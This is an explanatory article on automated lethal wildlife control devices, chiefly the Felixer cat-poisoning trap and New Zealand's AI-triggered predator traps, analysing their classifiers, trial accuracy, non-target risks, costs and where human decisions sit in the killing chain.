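# Automated lethal wildlife control devices and human oversight of killing decisions

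## What is an automated lethal wildlife control device, and where does a person decide?

An automated lethal wildlife control device is a machine that senses an animal, checks whether it belongs to a target species, and kills or poisons it with nobody present. The Felixer, an Australian example, squirts poison gel onto the fur of passing feral cats, which then lick it off. In New Zealand, several firms make traps that arm only when a camera recognises a possum, a rat or a stoat. Other such devices hunt starfish on coral reefs or aim lasers at flying insects.

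A device "decides" in the sense that its program compares sensor readings with a rule and, depending on the result, releases the firing mechanism or leaves it locked. The target is the species the rule is meant to pick out. Anything else in front of the device is a non-target, whether it is a kangaroo, a pet dog, a child or a tumbleweed.

### From the snap trap to the species classifier

A snap trap kills whatever presses its trigger, and a poison bait kills whatever eats enough of it. Neither identifies the animal, so people can influence which animals are killed only by indirect means, such as the size of the entrance, the smell of the lure or the choice of poison.

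Self-resetting traps removed one human task, resetting the trap after each kill. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation*, a catalogue of tools for New Zealand's campaign against introduced predators, includes the AT220, a self-resetting trap for possums and rats, and a compressed-air trap with no electronics that can kill up to 14 possums between services. A trap can therefore kill repeatedly and unattended without any technology to identify the animal.

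Predator Free NZ's *The future is now* describes the Spitfire, a New Zealand poison sprayer that uses weight and position sensors so that only a possum should set it off. The newer AT520-AI trap detects movement with proximity sensors and takes pictures with a camera, and it arms only after a program has matched the pictures to a target species.

That program is a species classifier. It assigns an image or a sensor reading to a species, usually with a score for how well it fits. Developers train most image classifiers on labelled examples; one pair of New Zealand models in the Department of Conservation's catalogue was trained on about two million trail-camera images. Early Felixers used a cruder method, measuring passing objects with LiDAR, which gauges distance with laser light, and applying rules about size, speed and angle. The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith, who follows rangers at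 work with the machine, describes this method in *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025) as a search for a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way. It sometimes misidentified koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs as targets.

### What 1080 is

Much of the Australian part of this subject concerns one poison, sodium fluoroacetate, or 1080. It is a salt of a compound that occurs naturally in 30 or more native Australian plants. An animal that swallows it converts it into fluorocitrate, which disrupts how cells produce energy, and the animal dies of respiratory failure. The conversion takes time, and Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, gives a delay of 30 minutes to 20 hours in mammals before the first signs, which include vomiting, anxiety and shaking.

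Species differ enormously in how much fluoroacetate they can tolerate. The review *Fluoroacetate in plants* puts dogs and other carnivores among the highly susceptible animals and reptiles and amphibians among the most tolerant, probably because their slow metabolism produces less fluorocitrate and leaves more time to excrete the poison. Many native Australian animals have additional tolerance because their ancestors lived among plants that contain fluoroacetate.

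*pH-Responsive Polymer Implants for the Protection of Native Mammals* gives an LD50 (the dose that kills half the animals receiving it) of 0.28 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for feral cats. That is about 1.1 milligrams for a 4-kilogram cat, and a Felixer cartridge holds 8 milligrams. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to consume ten cartridges to reach its LD50. A bilby, a small burrowing marsupial of about 1.1 kilograms, would need one and a half. They considered harm to either animal unlikely, but the margin for the bilby looks thin because some animals die at doses below the LD50.

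The poison therefore acts as a second filter after the classifier. A kangaroo misclassified as a cat will probably survive, but a small dog may well die. A trap that kills by force has no second filter, so sparing other animals depends entirely on its classifier.

### Why people want these machines

Cats are hard to control with older methods. They prefer live prey, so baits work mainly when prey is scarce. Read, the ecologist who created the Felixer, says in the Star Tribune's *In Australia, 'cats are just catastrophic'* that cats often avoid cage traps unless they are starving, and that the best hunters are the hardest to catch. The best hunters are presumably also the cats that reserve managers most want to remove.

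Baits also go to the wrong animals. Poison baiting is the principal means of controlling invasive predators in Australia, according to *Assessing Risks to Non-Target Species during Poison Baiting Programs for Feral Cats*, but the figures that Pedler and colleagues collected show that target animals take few of the baits. An earlier study at their own desert site found that foxes and wild dogs ate none of the meat baits meant for them, while birds carried off 57.5% of the baits, taking some across management boundaries. In Queensland, cats ate 3.1% of the baits that managers put out for them.

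Animals that take a bait do not necessarily die, though. PestSmart's *Position Statement on the Use of 1080* (2025), in which the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions defends the poison as essential, cites studies in which baiting did no measurable harm to quolls, which are cat-sized native carnivores, and quoll numbers rose as introduced predators declined. It also concedes that pet and working dogs are susceptible, and that foxes and birds sometimes move baits to places where dogs can find them. A device that keeps its poison inside until it fires at least avoids the risk of animals moving baits.

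Another reason to automate is to save labour. Volunteers and contractors in New Zealand spend hours walking to traps, and most inspections find that nothing has happened, according to the Department of Conservation's *New service makes remote trap monitoring more affordable* (2026). The service uses a small battery-powered sensor that sends an alert when an ordinary trap goes off. This saves the walk without identifying any animal, so labour costs alone do not justify a machine that chooses what to kill. Devices that recognise animals also need labour. Reardon-Smith found that rangers do not regard the Felixer as a machine they can set up and leave unattended, and Pedler and colleagues put its cost per cat close to that of a professional shooter.

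Tunnels, baffles and narrow entrances keep native birds out of ordinary traps, but they also deter wary predators. Predator Free NZ argues that a trap that recognises species and fires only at selected ones can be far more open and inviting. The trust campaigns for these tools and gives no catch figures, but its reasoning is plausible.

For now, these devices are little used. In *Current and emerging feral cat management practices in Australia*, 19 experts listed the ten techniques in use against feral cats. These ranged from aerial baiting and shooting to detector dogs and fences, and none was a device that identifies its own target.

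### The decisions behind one death

Seven decisions or actions lie behind each animal that such a device kills, and people still perform most of them.

A person first chooses the species and the place. In Australia, the local land management authority decides whether to use 1080 in an area. Where a device is placed within that area affects how often it fires. In the trial by Pedler and colleagues, Felixers on tracks beside predator-proof fences fired at cats 10.5 times per 100 trap nights (one trap night is one device set for one night), compared with 2.0 times on tracks away from fences. Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest scrape the ground in front of the sensors with a shovel until it was level enough.

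Next, someone sets how strong a match the device needs before it fires. In an image classifier, this is the confidence threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. The LiDAR Felixers instead had a stricter and a looser set of rules, which the manufacturer called "conservative" and "standard". People in the field could not choose freely between them, because the New South Wales parks service allowed only conservative mode for the first 24 months of the trial. In standard mode, the Felixers fired on about 40% of cat passes, up from about 20% in conservative mode, and on 2.25% of kangaroo passes, up from 0.41%. Whoever picks the mode therefore decides in advance, for all the animals that will pass, how much risk to kangaroos to accept in order to fire at more cats.

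Next, rangers generally run a Felixer in photo-only mode for several months, until it stops misrecognising local animals. In this mode it records what it would have fired at but releases nothing. Then they switch it to active. They also have to load it with poison capsules. Pedler and colleagues knew of 24 occasions in one phase of their trial when a cat survived a firing, 18 of them because staff had not loaded enough capsules.

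The machine performs the next two steps, identifying the animal and firing. A person then has to check the result and answer for it. The Felixer keeps a photograph with a time and place so that a person can review each firing, but the body may be hard to find, as collared cats died 230 to 700 metres from the device.

| Step | Snap trap or bait | Self-resetting trap | Camera that alerts a person | Device that recognises species |
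|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the species | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Choose the site | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Set the threshold | Person, through trigger, entrance or bait | Person, through trigger and entrance | Person, for the alert | Person, in software or by choice of mode |
| Arm | Person, for every kill | Person once, then machine | Person, with whatever weapon follows | Person once, then machine |
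| Identify the animal | Nobody | Nobody | Machine suggests, person confirms | Machine |
| Fire | The animal sets it off | The animal sets it off | Person | Machine |
| Check and answer | Person, on rounds | Person, on fewer rounds | Person, at the time | Person, afterwards |

An automated device takes a decision away from a person only if it replaces a method in which a person made that decision. A shooter looks at the animal before pulling the trigger, so when a Felixer replaces a shooter, a program checks the animal instead of a person. When a Felixer replaces a snap trap, the program adds a check, because nobody looks at the animal before a snap trap kills it. Whether that added check counts morally in the device's favour is a separate question.

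### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use three phrases for a person's place in a chain like this one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines them loosely. A human in the loop is directly involved, a human on the loop oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human out of the loop is absent from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the stricter version in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, which is based on who selects the target and who can stop the attack. When applied to the killing of animals, the terms mean the following.

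- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve each kill. New Zealand's conservation department has backed a thermal camera that identifies predators and notifies a user. If the user then goes out with a rifle, no animal dies without a human decision about that animal.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine acts alone, but a person can watch and stop it. One New Zealand system lets staff disable cage traps by radio when they cannot get out to visit them. Those traps catch animals alive; a self-firing kill trap with the same switch, and someone following its reports, would fit the term.
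- **Human out of the loop:** a person does neither. An armed Felixer on a desert track at night is the plain case, since nobody knows that a cat has come by until after it has fired.

A device's physical design limits when a person can decide whether to kill. Pedler and colleagues traced one cat's survival to a software fault that delayed firing by 60 milliseconds, which was enough for the gel to miss. Nobody can approve a photograph that quickly, so for a person to approve each kill, the device has to hold the animal in a cage or pen rather than shoot it as it walks past.

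The terms are also ambiguous because a process can contain several loops. *Principles into Practice*, on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. A pilot is in the loop that identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, but the missile then finds and tracks the aircraft with its own radar, without a human in the loop. The Felixer can cause the same confusion. Reardon-Smith concludes that automation has not taken the human out of the loop, and she is clearly right about the months of siting, training and repair. But the loop that matters for a killing decision is the one in which the individual animal is judged, and the Felixer has no person in that loop.

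A snap trap also kills without a person present, but it does not select targets, so it does not fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which has to "select and engage targets" after activation. The directive does not cover mines, the closest military equivalent to a snap trap.

### Counting hits and mistakes

Accuracy claims in this field rest on a few measures that are easy to confuse. All of them are based on passes. A pass is one occasion on which an animal or object moves in front of a device and the device records it, so one animal can make several passes. During the trial by Pedler and colleagues, a young cat that got into a fenced reserve went past a Felixer six times before the device fired on the seventh pass.

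The firing rate is the share of target passes at which the device fires. Across the whole trial, Felixers fired on 292 of 1,144 cat passes, or 25.5%. This is not a kill rate, because some firings missed and some cats survived being hit.

Target specificity is the share of non-target passes at which the device does not fire. The device fired wrongly on 11 of about 16,280 such passes (nine kangaroos, one bilby and one tumbleweed), a specificity of 99.93%. This figure is high partly because about 70% of the passes were small rodents, vehicles, or moving vegetation and debris, none of which looks much like a cat. For red kangaroos alone, the device fired on 8 of 1,191 passes, a specificity of 99.3%.

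Precision is the share of firings that were at a target. The Felixers fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox (also a target) and the 11 non-targets, so precision was 293 out of 304, or 96.4%. Roughly one firing in 28 was a mistake. This is much less reassuring than the 99.93% figure, although both come from the same machines on the same nights.

The gap comes from how rare the targets are. If *t* is the share of passes that are targets, *f* the firing rate and *s* the target specificity, then

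precision = *t* × *f* ÷ (*t* × *f* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *s*)).

In this trial *t* was only about 6.6%. If a tenth as many cats and foxes had come by, with everything else unchanged, the devices would have fired correctly about 29 times and wrongly the same 11 times, and precision would have dropped to about 73%. A successful control programme makes its targets rarer, so the proportion of firings that are wrong tends to rise even if the classifier gets no worse.

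## How does the Felixer choose and poison a feral cat, and what did its trials find?

The Felixer stands beside a track, fence or creek bed and points across it, so that a passing cat shows its flank. This side view is necessary because the program recognises a cat from the side and the gel has to land on fur that the cat will lick.

### One firing

*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) records why a LiDAR-equipped Felixer accepted or rejected each cat and fox it detected in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia. This model fires only if an animal meets four conditions.

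- It must not break the top sensor. Anything tall enough to do so, including most medium-sized and large dogs, blocks the firing whatever the other sensors register.
- Something must cross the bottom sensor, where a cat's legs should be.
- The animal must trigger both the left and the right sensor, and the two readings must be within 30 centimetres of each other.
- It must walk at a cat's normal pace. The gel would probably miss a faster animal, and a slower one may be a grazing kangaroo.

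If all four conditions hold, a latch releases a spring, which throws two millilitres of sticky gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 at the animal's side. The cat swallows the gel when it grooms its coat. The device locks itself for two minutes after firing.

Poisoned cats take hours to die. In the desert trial by Pedler and colleagues, four collared cats stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after the device fired. In an earlier trial on Kangaroo Island, summarised by Wayne and colleagues, eight collared cats died between 1 hour 41 minutes and more than 25 hours afterwards, up to 2.7 kilometres from the device. Three of the six collared cats that died in the desert had no visible gel on their fur, and only laboratory tests of the stomach and liver confirmed that they had been poisoned. The bodies lay on the surface, where scavengers could reach them. Pedler and colleagues therefore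 want tests of how much 1080 remains in and on the carcasses, and they advise caution near houses and public areas.

### Conservative, standard and AI modes

Conservative mode, the stricter of the two LiDAR settings, adds safeguards on height, speed and leg movement. The manufacturer recommends it where there are many other animals. Newer units combine a camera and an image classifier with the LiDARs, according to *Feral cat management tool*, a guide for Australian land managers.

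Pedler and colleagues used all three during their trial, which ran for 30 months and 4,642 trap nights in Sturt National Park, in far north-west New South Wales.

| Mode | Felixer model | Cat passes | Share fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.0 | 728 | 20.2% |
| Conservative | 3.1 | 155 | 22.6% |
| Standard | 3.0 | 155 | 40.0% |
| Standard | 3.1 | 68 | 42.6% |
| AI | 3.2 | 123 | 43.9% |

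The counts in this comparison add up to 1,229 passes, more than the 1,144 in the study's main table, so the decimals are not very reliable. The modes also ran at different times, because the parks service held back standard mode until the last six months. Still, the difference between conservative and standard mode is large, while standard and AI modes differ too little to mean much.

Any advantage of the AI model may lie in sparing other animals. The LiDAR models fired at non-target animals 11 times in 4,723 trap nights, while the AI model never did in 601. But at the LiDAR models' rate, only 1.4 such firings would be expected in 601 nights, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in four. The AI model may well be safer, but this trial was too short to show it.

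### Which animals it mistakes for cats

On the Australian mainland, most of the known mistakes involve kangaroos and their smaller relatives. All nine kangaroos that the desert Felixers fired at were moving slowly on all fours and triggered both side sensors. Five of these errors occurred in 222 kangaroo passes in standard mode, and four in 979 passes in conservative mode. The devices never fired during 273 passes by people, 2,389 by vehicles or 52 by dingoes.

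In their discussion, Pedler and colleagues report ten wrong firings at animals and give the rate as 0.03%. But the figures in their table give a rate of about 0.1%, or ten firings in about 9,400 passes by identified non-target animals, excluding people and vehicles.

Some of the Felixer's mistakes come from the site. Its rules assume a clear, level strip of ground, so obstructing or disturbing that strip can change what the device shoots. Wayne and colleagues compiled a table that includes early field results from *Target specificity of the felixer grooming “trap”* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019), in which the devices classed 21 of 218 passes by tammar wallabies and 8 of 189 by kangaroos as targets because a rock was blocking one of the sensors. The only bilby that a desert Felixer fired at walked past after staff had dragged the track smooth to show up cat footprints, which altered the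 ground in front of the unit.

A perfect record may also reflect the site more than the device. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports that 20 armed Felixers, set for six weeks in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia, fired at none of the 1,024 non-targets that passed. But the non-targets listed are mostly birds (358), vehicles (201), burrowing bettongs (165) and things nobody could identify (246), with no kangaroos or wallabies. Even for that mix, zero mistakes in 1,024 passes is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.

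The worst result came from Tasmania. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, tested the device there because Tasmanian devils and quolls overlap with cats in size, habitat and behaviour. They ran Felixers in a non-lethal mode at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries in Tasmania and one site in New South Wales, and recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable vertebrates. The devices classed 23.1% of 528 devil passes as targets, so armed devices would have fired at devils about 122 times. They classed only one of 507 spotted-tailed quoll passes (0.19%) and none of 154 eastern quoll passes as targets. Three of 25 wombat passes also counted as targets, but 25 passes are too few to give a reliable rate. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the Felixer could not reliably tell devils from cats, and they asked for tests of the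 AI version on devils.

In the jarrah forest, the choice of mode mattered even more than in the desert. Wayne and colleagues recorded one wrong classification in 4,296 detections in conservative mode and 28 in 3,733 in standard mode, counting both armed and photo-only periods. The error rate was about 30 times as high in standard mode, although the sites differed and some standard-mode units were deliberately placed where wallabies were common. The 28 errors involved 18 woylies (a small, critically endangered bettong), five western grey kangaroos, four tammar wallabies and one western brush wallaby. The chuditch, or western quoll, had been a concern because of its shape and gait, but the devices classified all 503 of its passes correctly.

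In *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study*, Bettink, Townsend and Durack (2023) ran Felixers in photo-only mode on farms and reserves around Dryandra Woodland National Park in Western Australia. The units classed no native animals as targets, but they did class eight lambs as targets in 683 triggers (1.2%). All eight came from a pilot in which the team placed a single unit where lambs would walk past it, and most were near the far edge of its range. Judging by the study's description of its equipment, the units had an AI camera working alongside the LiDARs and were in conservative mode, so neither precaution rules out this mistake. Bettink and colleagues recommend fencing lambs away from the devices or using the devices when no lambs are present.

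A single accuracy figure for the Felixer is nearly useless to a reserve manager, given these results. Felixers made almost no errors with birds and quolls but were wrong about nearly one in four passes by devils. The manager needs the error rate for each local species, which a photo-only period at the site can provide.

### What a dose does to the wrong animal

A mistaken firing is much less serious for some animals than for others. Wayne and colleagues calculated how many full cartridges an average adult of each species would have to swallow to reach its LD50.

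| Animal | Average adult weight | Cartridges to reach the LD50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 1.6 kg | 0.08 |
| Red fox | 6.5 kg | 0.10 |
| Feral cat | 4.4 kg | 0.19 |
| Dingo or wild dog | 14.5 kg | 0.20 |
| Chuditch | 1.4 kg | 1.2 |
| Quenda (a bandicoot) | 1 kg | 2.4 |
| Western brush wallaby | 8 kg | 7 |
| Tammar wallaby | 7 kg | 8 |
| Woylie | 1.35 kg | 19 |
| Western grey kangaroo | 40.5 kg | 238 |

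On these figures, every native animal that the jarrah forest devices misidentified as a cat would probably have survived. The gel also often misses small animals, which further improves their chances. In the armed trials, the devices fired at four woylies and hit each one only on the tail. A second dose is also unlikely because of the two-minute lockout and the average distance of 3.3 kilometres between devices.

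However, the table gives only averages for adults, and young animals weigh less. Some small native mammals have almost no margin of safety. A 50-gram antechinus, a mouse-like marsupial, would reach its LD50 with about 7% of a cartridge. Its size protects it, since Wayne and colleagues knew of no Felixer that had mistaken a mammal that small for a cat. The devil is a harder case because the Felixer wrongly targets it more often than any other native animal. Rickards and colleagues left open how likely a wrongly targeted devil is to swallow the gel, and they advised managers to time control carefully to protect juveniles.

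For anyone who has already decided to kill cats in the same forest, the Felixer is clearly more selective than traps or poison baits, which do more harm to other species. Experienced trappers using raised leghold traps there caught 4.8 non-target native animals and 0.6 cats per 100 trap nights. Of the native animals, 45% were injured and 12% died. When managers laid poison baits for cats, other animals took 67% to 88% of the baits and cats took 0.1%. An armed Felixer in conservative mode fired at 1.5 cats per 100 trap nights and at no native animals.

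### Why most cats walk past unharmed

Felixers used to fire at a much larger share of passing cats. Pedler and colleagues list rates of 82% in the trials by Read and colleagues, 77% in the fenced paddock, 59% on Kangaroo Island and 47% in the mainly Tasmanian trial, against 20% to 44% in their own. They think the manufacturer's later software explains much of the drop, because it made the rules for firing stricter. If so, the device became safer for other animals partly by firing at a smaller share of cats.

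Of 134 cat detections logged in the jarrah forest, about 19% failed the test because the bottom sensor did not pick up the legs as expected, 11% because the cat was too fast, 9% because it triggered only one of the side sensors, and 8% because it was too slow. The researchers caused most of the slow failures by putting monitoring cameras within a few metres of the Felixers at their first site, where cats probably stopped to look at the cameras or listen. After the team moved the cameras further away, only two more cats were too slow.

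Around Dryandra, the units worked best on cats between half a metre and two metres away, and worse on cats that were very close or more than 2.5 metres away. In a fenced reserve, a young cat got past a Felixer six times, and Pedler and colleagues suspect it was too small for the height of the sensors.

A missed pass might not matter much if the cat comes back. If *f* is the firing rate and every pass is an independent chance, the probability that a device fires at a cat at least once in *n* passes is

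1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Bettink and colleagues found a 42% firing rate around Dryandra (347 of 826 cat passes). At that rate, a cat that passes five times has a 93% chance of triggering at least one firing, if each pass is independent. They reasoned similarly that armed units would probably have fired eventually at every cat that passed.

The armed trials in the jarrah forest suggest this is too hopeful. In conservative mode, over 10 to 15 weeks, the Felixers fired at between 33% and 68% of the individual cats they detected. In standard mode they fired at all of them, but there were only five. Passes are not independent chances, because a cat that is small, habitually trots, or approaches at an angle may fail the test every time.

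Photo-only trials also overstate the device's performance. In conservative mode, Wayne and colleagues' Felixers classed 52% of cat passes as targets when unarmed and 31% when armed. In standard mode, the figures were 65% and 42%. This is probably because an unarmed device keeps counting the same relaxed cats night after night, whereas an armed one kills them or scares them off. The Dryandra and Tasmanian firing rates both come from photo-only trials, so they are probably higher than an armed device would achieve.

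### Why some cats survive, and what they learn

Pedler and colleagues recorded nine occasions when a Felixer fired at a cat wearing a satellite collar. Six of the cats died and three survived. One survived because a sticking latch released the gel too slowly to reach it, another because the software fired late, and nobody found out why the third survived. Later firings killed two of the three survivors.

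Earlier results were better. Six of seven cats died in pen trials, and all eight collared cats that Felixers fired at on Kangaroo Island died. In the fenced paddock, cameras never again recorded any of the 16 recognisable cats that the devices had fired at. (The paper's abstract says 22, but that counts every cat in the comparison, including some that no device had fired at.) In the jarrah forest, one of seven recognisable cats was recorded again, and it was the only one the gel had hit in the face instead of on the body. These samples are small, but they suggest that a clean hit on the flank is usually fatal and that most survivors live because the gel doesn't hit them properly.

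The survivors may then become very hard to kill. One collared male in the desert walked past a Felixer that had no cartridge in the slot, and the device fired with a loud noise but released no gel. Researchers tracked him for another nine months, and his collar showed him near Felixers, but none photographed him again. Another male survived three firings between May and August 2022, two of them from a unit with a faulty latch. He died only after a fourth firing, from an AI model of the Felixer, in May 2024.

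Most of the known survivals in that trial happened because staff loaded too few capsules. A cat that survives such an error can learn to avoid every other device.

Pedler and colleagues cite 2024 trials by Ryan-Schofield and colleagues in which up to 40% of collared cats avoided a Felixer at first, roughly double the rate among cats without collars. In the fenced paddock, separate cameras facing the Felixers recorded ten cat visits that the devices missed, apparently because the cats came close and then went around them. Collars are the best way to learn whether a cat died, but catching a cat to fit one seems to make it more wary of equipment, so trials that rely on collared cats may underestimate how well the Felixer works.

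### Do Felixers reduce the number of cats?

The fenced paddock trial gives the strongest evidence that Felixers can reduce cat numbers, because several independent measures agreed and there was a comparison area. Moseby and colleagues estimated that the paddock held about 48 cats before the six-week trial and 17 afterwards. A separate tally of firings, deaths and cats shot at the end gave 53 and 19. Cat tracks fell from 14 to 4 per kilometre, while in a neighbouring paddock without Felixers they stayed at about eight. But the trial paddock had nearly one device per square kilometre and a fence that kept new cats out. It also held about 2 cats per square kilometre, against 0.2 to 0.7 in most natural country, and the cartridges were stronger, with 12 milligrams of 1080 each.

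The effect is much harder to detect without a fence. Wayne and colleagues armed up to eight Felixers in each of four areas of about 14,000 hectares. They compared cat detections in the 28 days before and after with detections at a reference site at least 10 kilometres away.

| Trial | Cats fired at | Change at Felixer site | Change at reference site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −23% | +43% |
| 2 | 4 | +3% | +19% |
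| 3 | 17 | −49% | −44% |
| 4 | 5 | +4% | −18% |

Only the first trial showed a statistically significant effect compared with its reference site. In the third, the Felixers fired at 17 cats and detections halved, but detections fell almost as much at the reference site, which had no Felixers. Within about six weeks of the team removing the devices, detections at the treated site rose above those at the reference site, which suggests that new cats had moved in. The project had aimed to remove at least 60% of the cats, but the researchers could not establish that they had done so at any site, partly because more than half of the detections were of black cats that nobody could tell apart.

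The devices also fired at foxes, but the trials gave no evidence that this reduced fox activity. Fox detections fell at only one of the four Felixer sites, by 24%, and they fell by 28% at its reference site over the same period. Wayne and colleagues say foxes may lick up too little gel to die, and suggest setting newer units not to fire at foxes until someone checks this.

For the last 12 months of their main trial, in the desert, Pedler and colleagues compared a partly fenced area of 10,400 hectares, where they ran up to nine Felixers, with open park next to it. Cameras recorded 19.1 cat detections per 100 trap nights inside and 45.7 outside. The difference is large and statistically significant (*P* < 0.001), but the test compares monthly readings from only one treated area and one untreated area. It shows that cat activity was higher in the untreated area that year, but not that the Felixers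 were the reason, because the two areas also differed in their fences and in how easily cats could enter. Cats also moved between the areas, Felixers had stood along the edge of the comparison area the previous year, and a professional shooter worked in the treated area in the final month. Pedler and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and attribute them to the cost of replicating a trial on this scale.

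In late 2021, the treated area had an estimated 0.35 cats per square kilometre, or about 36 cats in all. Over the next year and a half, Felixers there fired at cats 190 times. Even allowing for misses and repeat firings, this probably means that the devices killed many more cats than lived there at any one time and that others kept replacing them. Felixers in open country therefore seem to hold cat numbers down for as long as they stay in place, rather than clear an area in one go.

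Read founded the company that makes the Felixer and owns shares in it, and Moseby holds shares through another firm. Both co-wrote the paper on the desert trial, which declares these interests and states that neither helped collect or analyse the Felixer data. Read also co-wrote the papers on the 2019 trials, the fenced-paddock trial and the Tasmanian trial. His involvement did not prevent the Tasmanian paper from reporting the device's worst failure. But a state conservation department and a regional land-care body ran the jarrah forest trial, which Read only reviewed, and it found the least effect on cat numbers.

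### Faults and costs

The Felixer works unattended but still breaks down. In the desert trial, the three models were each out of action for an average of 15% to 18% of nights. Trigger latches seized in the dust until the maker switched the lubricant from oil to graphite, and the later models had trouble with chargers and solar panels. Every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once, and the software needed 11 upgrades. In the jarrah forest, the devices were out of action on 9% of nights, and tree shade left some without enough power in winter.

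Pedler and colleagues put the cost of the main desert deployment at AUD 112,997, or AUD 219 a day. They calculated that it cost AUD 274 per cat in July 2023 and AUD 597 in August. They compared this with a professional shooter, who cost AUD 299 per cat in August and AUD 571 in October, when there were fewer cats.

That comparison favours the Felixer because July was a good month, with 24 cats fired at. Dividing the cost of the whole deployment by all 190 firings gives about AUD 595 per cat, and leaving out the 24 cats known to have survived raises it to about AUD 680. The shooter was also hunting the same cats at the same time, so each method affected the other's results. The Felixer's advantage is that it works all year and in any weather, whereas a shooter comes for five nights.

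The cost comparison changes when the target is a single cat. When the young cat got into the fenced reserve, staff tried 210 nights of cage trapping, 540 nights of leghold trapping and 15 nights of spotlighting, some of it with a thermal scope and a drone. Staff time for the whole effort cost about AUD 30,000. The Felixers cost AUD 8,210, and one of them killed the cat 30 days after staff first detected it.

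## How do New Zealand's AI-triggered predator traps decide to fire?

New Zealand's Predator Free 2050 campaign began in 2016 and aims to remove every rat, possum and mustelid (stoats, ferrets and weasels) from the country by 2050. The government has since added feral cats to the list. Morton (2023), in *Predator Free 2050*, reported that the campaign was far from meeting its interim goals for 2025, which included clearing all offshore islands of mammalian predators.

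Distinguishing target animals from protected ones is easier in New Zealand than in Australia. Bats are New Zealand's only native land mammals, so the traps need to kill mammals while sparing mostly birds. No native species looks as much like a stoat as a Tasmanian devil looks like a cat.

### The predators that stay outside the box

The usual trap for stoats and rats is the DOC 200, a spring trap named after the Department of Conservation (DOC) and housed in a wooden box to protect birds. RNZ's *Questions after kiwi found dead in trap* specifies an entrance no larger than 60 by 60 millimetres and an entry chamber at least 130 millimetres long, so that a kiwi cannot reach the trap plate with its beak. The trap can therefore catch only stoats that are willing to squeeze through an entrance that small.

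Over the years, a trap network kills the animals that are willing to enter traps and leaves those that are not. Waiheke Island has about 1,800 DOC 200 traps, according to Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*, and still has stoats. Jenny Holmes, the director of the island's eradication project, points out that every remaining stoat has had the chance to enter a wooden box and has chosen not to. Some may have learned from a bad experience, and others may always have been wary.

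Ordinary rats often refuse to enter traps too. Predator Free NZ's *AI thermal camera gives new insights for better trapping* describes how a volunteer group in Hanmer Springs rented a thermal camera to watch its DOC 200 traps. Rats inspected the boxes thoroughly, went partway in and turned round, or sat on the lid. One hedgehog showed interest in a trap for a week without entering, and the group eventually caught it with the help of a dog.

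Developers therefore want to replace the box with a program that recognises the animal.

### The Multi-trap, step by step

In the Multi-trap, made by the New Zealand company Critter Solutions, an AI classifier triggers the kill. The trap has no plate for an animal to step on and no bait bar to pull.

1. An animal comes in through an open entrance, attracted by a lure.
2. A camera and other sensors record it, and a program inside the trap compares it with the species that the user has selected, such as rats or stoats. This needs no network connection.
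3. The program must recognise a target with a score above the confidence threshold. The user sets this, usually at about 95%, and the animal has to reach it three separate times.
4. The program checks that the animal is in the right position for a humane kill.
5. The trap fires, within a fraction of a second of recognising the animal.
6. It resets itself. If it has a connection, it can also send the user a notification and a picture.

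Requiring three confirmations protects against a single bad image, such as a blurred frame in which a wing looks like a tail. It gives less protection against errors that repeat from one picture to the next, because three pictures of the same bird in the same poor light are likely to be misread in the same way. It also gives a fast animal more time to leave, and the number of stoats missed as a result would depend on how quickly the camera takes its pictures.

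The program has to check the animal's position as well as its species because the trap is open. It lacks the tunnel and plate that, in a box trap, force the animal into roughly the right place before the bar comes down.

Helen Blackie, the company's research lead, says one trap has killed several rats and possums within hours, whereas a trap that needed resetting by hand would have caught only one. Her colleague Kenji Irie told Morton in 2023 that the trap had killed every possum it had identified and fired at. He gave no number of kills, and his claim doesn't cover possums the program failed to recognise. Independent trials have confirmed part of his claim. The trap passed humane-kill tests for rats, stoats and possums, and now has the top grade, Class A, under the national welfare guidelines.

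Some target species are harder to classify than others. Critter Solutions also uses its traps against feral cats in Australia, where possums are native and protected. Blackie says in RNZ's *NZ innovators using artificial intelligence traps in conservation fight against pests* (2025) that a black possum and a black cat can look very similar, so the training images have to cover such cases. A trap's good record with New Zealand birds is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with Australian possums.

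### AT220, AT220-AI and AT520-AI

The AT220, a self-resetting trap made by NZ AutoTraps, kills possums and rats but does not recognise them. Its main protection for birds is a light sensor that switches it off during the day. This protects birds that sleep at night, but kākā (large forest parrots) and kea (their mountain relatives) are also active after dark.

The AI versions add a camera and a classifier, which arms the trap only when it detects a target. Jonathan Clark of FTP Solutions, which developed the system with NZ AutoTraps, said the AT520-AI's program classifies each image in about a twentieth of a second (Gray, 2024, *Trap maker unleashes AI in the war against possums*).

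By default, the trap can fire only if the score for a target reaches 80%, according to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain*. If the program recognises a kea or a weka (a flightless native bird about the size of a chicken), it locks the trap for a set period.

The Southern Lakes Sanctuary, a conservation group around Queenstown, uses the same 80% setting on its AT220-AI traps. RNZ's *Our Changing World* (2025) presents this as a cautious choice, although 80% is also the default on the AT520-AI. Different programs can give different scores to the same picture, so 80% is not necessarily laxer than the Multi-trap's 95%.

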